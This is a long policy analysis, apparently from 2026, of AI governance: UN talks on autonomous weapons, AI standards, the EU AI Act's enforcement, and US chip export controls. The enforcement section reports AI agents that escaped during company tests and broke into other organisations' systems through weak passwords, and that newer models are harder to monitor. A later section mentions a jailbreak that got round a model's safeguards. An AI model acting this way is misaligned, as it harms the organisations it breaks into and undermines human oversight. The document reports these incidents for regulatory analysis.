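Guterres wanted states to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. The Red Cross worries that these weapons cannot reliably tell a soldier who is still fighting from one who is wounded or trying to surrender, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). In October, 163 states voted in the General Assembly for negotiations on rules for these weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China was among nine that abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

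The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a binding agreement. Russia had called talks on restrictions "premature", according to WFTV's *Killer drones face a reckoning*. On the first day, Russia blocked the agenda by objecting to admitting the EU and civil society groups as observers. The United States wanted a five-year process leading to a non-binding text.

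The conference ended on 21 November with its 128 parties agreeing only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) adds that the experts may recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both have a point, since states have moved from discussing elements of an instrument to writing one, but any party can still block the result in 2028.

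Accounts differ on what France and Germany wanted. WGCU lists them among at least 50 states that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report by Antena 3 based on The Guardian's, says both preferred a non-binding agreement. It also reports that China was open to a new protocol, and that diplomats thought the Americans had looked for a compromise while Russia obstructed the talks. Several military powers had doubts, but under a consensus rule Russia's objections were enough to block agreement.

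Five states have a veto in the Security Council, while all 128 parties to the weapons convention have one. The advantage is that any agreement the convention passes has the consent of the countries with the weapons. This process worked in 1995, when the parties banned blinding lasers before armies had come to rely on them. By contrast, armies and companies have already invested heavily in the AI that states would be limiting. The convention's record is also thin, although Antena 3's claim that it has produced no new weapons law in 30 years overlooks a 2003 protocol on unexploded munitions.

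Governments can also negotiate outside a blocked forum, as those tired of waiting for a ban on landmines did with the Ottawa Convention of 1997. The United States never joined, though WGCU reports that over time it stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpile. A treaty can therefore influence countries outside it, but the influence may not last. In 2024 the United States agreed to supply landmines to Ukraine, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the convention.

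The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 is a precedent for creating an AI agency without consensus. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the text, so its supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. The Assembly could also open negotiations on an AI agency by majority vote. That could produce a treaty, but inspectors would not gain access to a data centre in the United States or China until that country ratified it.

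The weapons talks are a harsh test of what states might agree on civilian AI, because governments want these weapons for current wars and any state in the forum can block a decision. The talks are good evidence against requiring an AI agency to decide by consensus, but weaker evidence that states could never agree to create such an agency.

### Why the Bridgetown summit left out military AI

The Bridgetown summit opened two days after the Geneva conference ended. Global Issues reported beforehand that the summit would not discuss military uses of AI, but gave no reason. The most likely reason is that the UN already handles civilian and military AI separately. The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue have no military remit, and the *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* uses the same eleven-stage lifecycle as the 2024 civilian resolution but excludes civilian AI.

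The division was practical in Bridgetown because the organisers expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts, and another argument about weapons could have taken over the one-day meeting. Guterres still raised the subject, according to allAfrica, telling Mottley that the capacity to weaponise AI was concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies, and that letting a machine choose whom to kill was "absolutely unacceptable".

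Limiting an international agency to civilian AI would seriously handicap its inspectors. Nuclear safeguards have a similar gap, because a state may withdraw material from them for permitted military uses, such as submarine reactors, under arrangements with the IAEA. But enriched uranium is a physical material, and the state has to account for the quantity when it returns to safeguards. A model trained in a military data centre could move to a civilian company as a file, and the agency would have no right to ask where it came from. The agency could close part of this gap by requiring evidence of a model's training before anyone used it commercially, wherever the training had taken place.

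## Western standards, joint testing and regional law

An international agency would need agreed tests and rules before its inspectors could do much. Western governments and companies already produce both, mostly through voluntary standards and joint testing. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against frontier developers since 2 August 2026.

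### How committees write a technical standard

A technical standard describes an agreed way to make, test or manage something. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), write AI standards in a joint committee. ISO's members are national standards bodies. China takes part alongside the United States and many European countries, so these standards are only loosely "Western".

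A new ISO standard goes through four main steps:

1. A national body proposes it, and the committee's members vote on whether to start.
2. A working group of experts writes a draft. Their employers, often technology companies or consultancies, usually pay for their time.
3. National bodies send comments, and the experts revise the text.
4. National bodies vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

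Developing an ISO/IEC standard usually takes between 18 months and three years. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A company must assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor can then certify it. The certificate covers the company's procedures, so a developer with a well-documented process for testing its agents could pass the audit even if its tests are too easy.

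The American equivalent is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. NIST published it in January 2023, after workshops and two public drafts. Anyone could comment, but NIST decided on the final text without a vote.

The framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For example, a hospital that wants a chatbot to sort patients by urgency would name someone responsible (govern), list the languages its patients speak (map), test how often the chatbot misses a heart attack in each language (measure), and perhaps have a nurse check every case rated as minor (manage). The framework sets no pass mark, so the hospital decides what rate of missed heart attacks is acceptable.

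### How a voluntary standard becomes hard to avoid

Buyers can make a standard compulsory for their suppliers. If a health ministry requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in a tender, a company without one cannot win the work. A bank can write the NIST framework into a contract and sue a supplier that ignores it.

Legislators can also reward companies for following a standard. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives companies a defence if they substantially follow NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. The EU goes further with "harmonised" standards, which give companies that follow them a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume they meet the parts of the law the standard covers. Companies may prove compliance another way, but that is usually more expensive and less certain.

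World trade rules give standards influence in countries that did not help write them. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade generally requires members to base their technical regulations for goods on international standards where suitable ones exist. A small country that wants a different rule for AI in medical devices may have to justify it.

### The late European standards

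Two associations of national standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards for the AI Act in a committee called JTC 21. The Commission originally asked for them by April 2025. Adam Leon Smith, a specialist in AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the subject, limited resources and the need for agreement within an unusually large and diverse committee. Some of the Act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international work, so the committee could not simply copy ISO's standards.

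In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the development of standards. If national members approve a draft at the enquiry stage, when they comment and vote on it, the draft can now skip the final formal vote. Comments from the enquiry are held for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), which calls the measure exceptional and temporary. A smaller group would also finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members thought the changes could undermine consensus. Their worry is reasonable, because companies may use a flawed version until the revision appears, even if a patients' group finds the flaw during the enquiry.

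One of the first standards is EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* lists its adoption on 12 July 2026 and its entry into force on 14 October. Even then, companies do not get the presumption of conformity until the European Commission has reviewed the standard and had its reference published in the EU's Official Journal, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

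The EU has postponed the rules that these standards support. Duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The postponement does not affect general-purpose models, whose developers can use a code of practice until harmonised standards for these models exist.

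### Joint tests by national institutes

Management standards are of little use for measuring what a frontier model can do. Several governments have set up AI safety or security institutes for that purpose. In November 2024, ten members formed an international network: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The group started as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, with the UK as coordinator. The new name drops "safety", and members now describe their work as strengthening the science of evaluation. Britain's AI Security Institute reports that members met again in Seoul this year (UK AISI, 2026).

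The network's first joint exercise, in October and November 2024, compared testing methods. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight Meta model, on three public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 checks whether a model can answer questions about a passage and recognise when the passage contains no answer. MMMLU covers general knowledge in many languages.

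Each team recorded choices that can change a score, such as the prompt's wording, the maximum length of an answer and the "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is. At zero, the model picks the most probable next piece of text each time, so two laboratories are more likely to get the same answer. The teams also ran the tests on two software platforms to see how well their tools could work together. None of the three benchmarks measures whether a model is dangerous, but institutes that cannot reproduce each other's maths scores are unlikely to agree on how well a model can hack.

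In February 2025, Singapore, Japan and the UK led an exercise to test how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to Australia's Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The prompts covered five areas, including privacy, violent crime and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others. The reliability of automated graders also varied, which is a problem because automated grading makes large tests affordable.

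The network then tested AI agents in a July 2025 exercise that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science described agent testing as a developing science and wanted to refine the methods. Agents are harder to test than chatbots because they take many steps, and two testers may disagree about which step failed.

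This is the sort of work that Guterres's comparable assessments would need. The work has not yet given governments a common basis for refusing a model, and the network has no power to demand access to models. The United States is listed as a tester only in the first exercise, although the participants named for the second and third include every other member of the network. If American experts stay away, the institutes will have less contact with the government best placed to obtain unreleased models.

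### General-purpose models under the EU AI Act

The EU can demand access, and its AI Act places basic duties on companies that offer general-purpose models there, wherever they are based. Companies must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* exempts open-source models from the first two duties unless they carry "systemic risk". That term covers risks from the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU, for example by harming public health or security.

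Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities associated with systemic risk if its total training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute from later stages counts too, so a model that took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and another 3 × 10²⁴ to adapt would exceed the threshold. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

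Companies have four additional duties for models with systemic risk, according to *Article 55*:

- test the model by recognised methods, including attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

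The Act requires the Commission to update the compute threshold when technology makes this necessary. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments wanted an update, but the Commission had not committed to making one. Tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months, according to the same report. A threshold that catches too many models wastes some of the regulator's attention, but it does less harm under the Act than in a treaty that bans training above a limit, because exceeding the Act's threshold only triggers extra duties. Raising the threshold also carries a risk, since better algorithms can give smaller models dangerous abilities.

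Most of the relevant developers have signed the EU's code of practice to show that they comply, according to the European Commission. Signing is voluntary, as it is for the G7's code of conduct, but a developer that does not sign the EU code must show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

### Access, withdrawal and fines

The Commission prefers to begin with informal talks. If those fail, it has four increasingly serious powers:

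1. It can require documents and information.
2. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* lets it request access through the model's programming interface or to source code.
3. It can request that the company reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*. It can also make a company's own promises to reduce a risk legally binding.
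4. It can fine a company that breaks the rules or refuses any of these requests.

The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could pay up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. The Commission must show the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the amount.

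Losing the European market would probably deter a developer that expects billions from a new model more than the fine would. The same law sets higher penalties for some other breaches. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Companies that break this ban can be fined up to 7% of turnover or €35 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

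### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could help it learn what a company leaves out.

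In September, after the news about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order". He said the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the Commission is looking into incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's is the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. The models got in through weak passwords or access points that required no login, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies voluntarily provided documents, which the AI Office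 considered insufficient.

On 6 November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents but that she still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies did not always know what their agents were doing. Any duty to report incidents, including the one in several UN proposals, is limited because companies can report only the incidents they notice.

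The Commission also asked about reports that newer frontier models are harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It was still gathering information in late November. Hardwareluxx had found no established breach or sanction by mid-October. The Commission's enforcement so far therefore consists of questions, which it asked quickly. It is too early to tell whether the Commission would remove a popular model from the market.

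### Whether the Act covers accidents during testing

The investigation may face a legal obstacle because the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Lawyers therefore doubt that the Act covers agents that escaped during a company's internal tests. Hardwareluxx reports that a Commission official told Euronews the Act could apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market.

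The Act's wording supports both sides. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research or development before release. But developers must assess systemic risks that arise from "development", which would make little sense if the Act did not apply at all before release. The Commission's case looks stronger if the model was already on sale when the company tested it than if no customer had yet used it. A court may have to decide, though legislators could settle the question sooner by making the duty to contain a model apply from the start of training.

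Access to evidence will not settle every dispute either. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers still partly define what counts as safe, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when testing can stop. She proposes a public classification that would make these choices visible without dictating them. This would be an easy improvement, although a regulator that sees a poor choice also needs grounds for rejecting it. In an open letter described by Uuk in a Future of Life Institute newsletter, campaigners and researchers go further and urge the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about compute and test results.

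### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI extends beyond the EU but requires much less of developers. It covers AI systems from design to decommissioning, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). It aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

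The main obligations apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each state chooses whether to apply the convention's rules to other companies or address the risks by other suitable means. A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, provided those activities respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights.

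The convention also requires each state to assess whether it needs a moratorium, a ban or another measure for uses of AI that the state itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government might, for example, examine facial recognition at political protests and suspend it, or it might conclude that no use of AI in the country raises a problem. The duty is firmer than a General Assembly recommendation, but a state can meet it without banning anything, and it does not concern the training of powerful models.

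The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU were among the ten signatories when the convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, according to Irish Tech News' *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI*. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. Later signatures listed in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, on Overheid.nl's Dutch government treaty database, bring the total to at least 15 states and the EU.

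Ratification has been slower. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch database shows no ratification by Canada, Japan, Israel or Georgia. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three. American ratification looks unlikely while President Trump opposes international control of AI.

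### Who writes the rules

Western rules are much more detailed than the UN proposals. The Call for Control asks for "sufficient" access to models without defining it, whereas the AI Act explicitly includes access to source code, lets the Commission appoint its own experts and sets a fine for refusing access. A company that wants European customers has to take the Act seriously even if its own government dislikes it. Developers may also find it cheaper to run one set of safety tests for all their markets, which would benefit people outside Europe too.

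Speed is a less convincing advantage. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models until more than five years later. The standards for high-risk systems are not yet complete. This is faster than the talks on autonomous weapons, which have lasted thirteen years, but slow relative to AI development.

Critics object, with some reason, that companies and rich states write rules that everyone else has to follow. Drafting a standard takes years of meetings, and a company that sells AI can more easily afford to send an engineer to all of them than a consumer group or a small ministry can. A complainant to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, had questioned the Commission about transparency in CEN and CENELEC and about the range of experts in JTC 21. The network of institutes includes no Latin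 American country and only one African country. China plans to promote its own testing standards through WAICO, partly in response to this imbalance, but this could create a similar one.

The US government can change NIST's framework on its own, and foreign users, such as a hospital that has built its procedures around the framework, have no vote. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

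Still, company engineers often know things that regulators do not, and a standard written without their help might be impossible to test. Widening the committees would be more sensible than excluding industry. Governments could pay for experts from poorer countries and consumer groups to attend, and committees could publish who employs each member. Joint testing has already gained from wider membership, as the prompts in Kiswahili show.

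The bank in Nairobi from the earlier example would still be in a weak position. If the Californian company also sold its model in the EU, it would have to report a serious incident to the AI Office, but the Act gives Kenya's regulator no right to see the report. Confidentiality rules protect the trade secrets in the report, but the Commission could publish summaries without them and send those to the UN scientific panel.

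## Export controls on chips and models

American export controls require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. Unlike the EU's AI Act, they mostly work before a model exists, by limiting who can get the chips to train one. The United States can do this without a treaty because American companies design most of the leading AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules.

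### A list, a licence and a long reach

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled goods that includes AI chips whose performance exceeds a technical threshold. Exporters need a licence to send these chips to certain countries. BIS almost always refuses applications reviewed under a "presumption of denial", while those given "case-by-case review" have a real chance of approval.

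BIS can also act against a single company. It can add a foreign firm to the Entity List, which restricts what others may sell to it, or send an exporter an "is-informed" letter, which requires a licence for a particular item without changing the public list.

The foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with American technology. A rule that covered only shipments from America would achieve little, since factories in Taiwan make most of the chips. If a company in Shanghai designs an AI chip and orders it from a Taiwanese factory that uses American machines, the factory may need the US government's permission to deliver it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes one such case, in which BIS put two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries on the Entity List and required chip factories to get a licence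 before supplying them.

### Measuring a chip

The main threshold uses a figure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits used to store each number. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800, above the threshold of 4,800. It works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the TPP is the same.

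| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 0.5 times |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 1.04 times |
| Nvidia H100, H800 and H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 3.3 times |
| AMD MI325X | 1,300 | 20,800 | 4.3 times |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 7.5 times |

The first US rule, in October 2022, applied only if a chip's processing performance score reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower connections to other chips. The rule allowed Nvidia to sell them in China, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

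The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. The rules dropped the test of connection speed and added a limit on performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. They also created a lower band of controls, which began at a TPP of 2,400 for most chips and 1,600 for denser ones.

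Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below those limits. Its TPP of 2,368 was 32 points below the lower band, and its density of about 2.9 was below the 3.2 at which the rules would have covered it despite its lower TPP. Nvidia also gave it faster memory than the H100. Memory speed often limits how quickly a model can answer users, so the H20 was good for running finished models, though poor for training them. The US government required a licence for it in April 2025, then let sales resume that summer in return for 15% of the revenue.

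Engineers can design chips to stay under any fixed threshold. BIS could set the threshold much lower, but it would then have to license exports of many chips used for gaming and ordinary office work.

### The tiered rule and the H200

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could have bought chips fairly freely, while countries under an American arms embargo, including China, would have received almost none. Most other countries would have had a national quota of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

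After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally rescind most of the rule until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Trump had meanwhile loosened the controls on China. On 8 December 2025 he said that China could buy the H200 if the US government received 25% of the proceeds, according to JD Supra (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. It allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

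- shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of the quantity sold for use in the United States
- American customers will face no delays
- an independent American laboratory will check the chips' performance
- the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely

In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described chip deliveries to China as negligible. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that deliveries began in August, after China issued its own import permits case by case.

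The volume then grew. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, but announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them. Nvidia gave no reason. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

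These figures are hard to reconcile. At an assumed $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 H200s, whereas 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Most of the chips in Hong Kong therefore cannot be part of that quarter's sales. Even 96,000 chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, enough for a very large training run, so the trade is no longer small.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. As controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

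A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts remote access to US AI chips. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s. Running continuously, 750 H100s would need just over a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so the rule covers quite small customers. It counts the combined capacity of linked data centres, so splitting a large order between them does not avoid the licence requirement.

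The owner of a foreign data centre may also need a licence if it starts renting its existing chips to Chinese customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The legal basis for this is uncertain. BIS had previously advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and it had supported a bill to change that, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

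### The June controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The rescinded Diffusion Rule would also have controlled the weights of some of the most powerful closed models. The government instead used an is-informed letter for its June 2026 order to Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter on 12 June. It required a licence before Anthropic could export Fable or Mythos or give any foreign person access to them. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

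The government has not published the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) points out, so its reasons are known mainly from Anthropic. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable's safeguards. It had seen the technique used to find a few minor, already known software flaws, and argued that other public models could find them too. It also warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

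Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but it also wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. That standard is reasonable, and the June order did not meet it.

The government lifted the controls after 18 days. Gokkoyun's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that it first let "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 in late June, and that Anthropic prepared to restore wider access from 1 July. Lutnick's letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), said a licence was "no longer required".

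Export law is a poor tool for this kind of risk. An American criminal can do as much harm with a jailbreak as a foreign criminal can, but the order applied only to foreigners. It would also have done little to restrict an open-weight model, because American export rules generally exempt technology that is already public.

### Pax Silica

Export controls work better if other suppliers apply them too. The United States has therefore been building Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the AI supply chain from minerals to data centres. Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) reports that the United States signed the founding declaration on 12 December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* dates the signing to 11 December and also lists the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates as members.

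The Pax Silica partnership had 24 member countries by late June 2026 (The National, *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives*, 2026). That week the European Commission signed its declaration for the EU (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

Pax Silica is less restrictive than the tiered rule. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* finds that it focuses more on deals and less on restricting access to frontier AI than Biden's policies did. Some observers still see it as a "club" whose members could cut off others' access to chips, according to a 2026 Carnegie Endowment study of what India might gain from joining.

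In June, nearly three dozen countries signed a separate Pax Silica declaration that favours pro-growth policies over strict rules for AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). This could make some of the partnership's members less willing to accept common rules at the UN, but members can still support them. Singapore, which helped found Pax Silica, also signed the Call for Control and raised the idea of a UN framework convention.

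### What the controls have achieved

China's small share of the leading compute is consistent with the controls working, but American companies have also spent far more on data centres. Estimates of each country's share may leave out hidden or rented chips.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute by renting overseas and another 7% through smuggling. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* notes that both routes are now under scrutiny. If the United States closed them completely and China found no substitute, China would lose about 40% of that compute. If its supply would otherwise double every year, the loss would set it back about nine months. Enforcement will be imperfect, so the delay would probably be shorter.

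Smuggling is especially difficult to measure. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to work from seizures, press reports and gaps in sales data. One investigation, made public on the day Trump announced the H200 sales, involved $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift* (2026). That would be about 6,400 chips at $25,000 each.

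Researchers found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest training on Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. The finding supports earlier claims by American officials, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Researchers cannot determine from the patterns how many chips a developer used, or whether the chips were smuggled or rented. Until November, many companies believed that renting was legal.

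Estimates of how far China trails the frontier depend on the measure. Stanford's index shows only a small gap in test scores. Epoch AI combined many tests into a single scale and measured how long Chinese models took to match each American score. Between 2023 and 2025 the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Since many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, this is also a rough guide to how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Models released since then may have changed the gap.

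Neither measure can show what effect the controls had. The controls began less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so there is no useful earlier period for comparison. Chinese developers can also train on the answers of American models, which narrows the gap between the models but not the difference in hardware. A company short of chips may build an excellent model but be unable to serve many customers, which test scores don't measure.

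Taken together, the evidence suggests that the controls have slowed China but have not kept its developers far from the frontier.

### Time and bargaining power

The best argument for export controls is that they give American developers time to work on safety. A seven-month lead would let developers spend a few months on this work without being overtaken, which is partly why Amodei supports limits on chip exports. But nothing obliges the companies to use the time that way. They could spend it building a stronger model instead, in which case the controls would have strengthened America's position in AI without making the technology safer.

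Controls could also help in negotiations. The United States might offer China chips in return for inspections or common tests, and threaten to withhold them again if China broke the agreement. Chinese companies want the best hardware. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", The Indian Express reported.

The H200 sales show that the United States is far from using chips this way. The licence conditions protect American customers and keep track of remote users, but they do not require Chinese developers to test their models or report incidents. Beijing also restricted imports of the H200 because it wants companies to buy Chinese chips. Offering older chips therefore gives Washington little influence, and significant leverage probably depends on newer ones.

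Congress may soon pass laws that could make it harder for a president to promise China chips in exchange for an agreement on AI. Besides the Chip Security Act, the annual defence package is due to include the AI Overwatch Act, aimed at chip sales to China, and the Match Act, aimed at sales of chipmaking equipment, according to Eastland.

### Trust and the cost to other countries

After the November rule, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and accused the United States of departing from what the two presidents had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In December 2024, China responded to an earlier round of chip controls by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. It has suspended that ban until 27 January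 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

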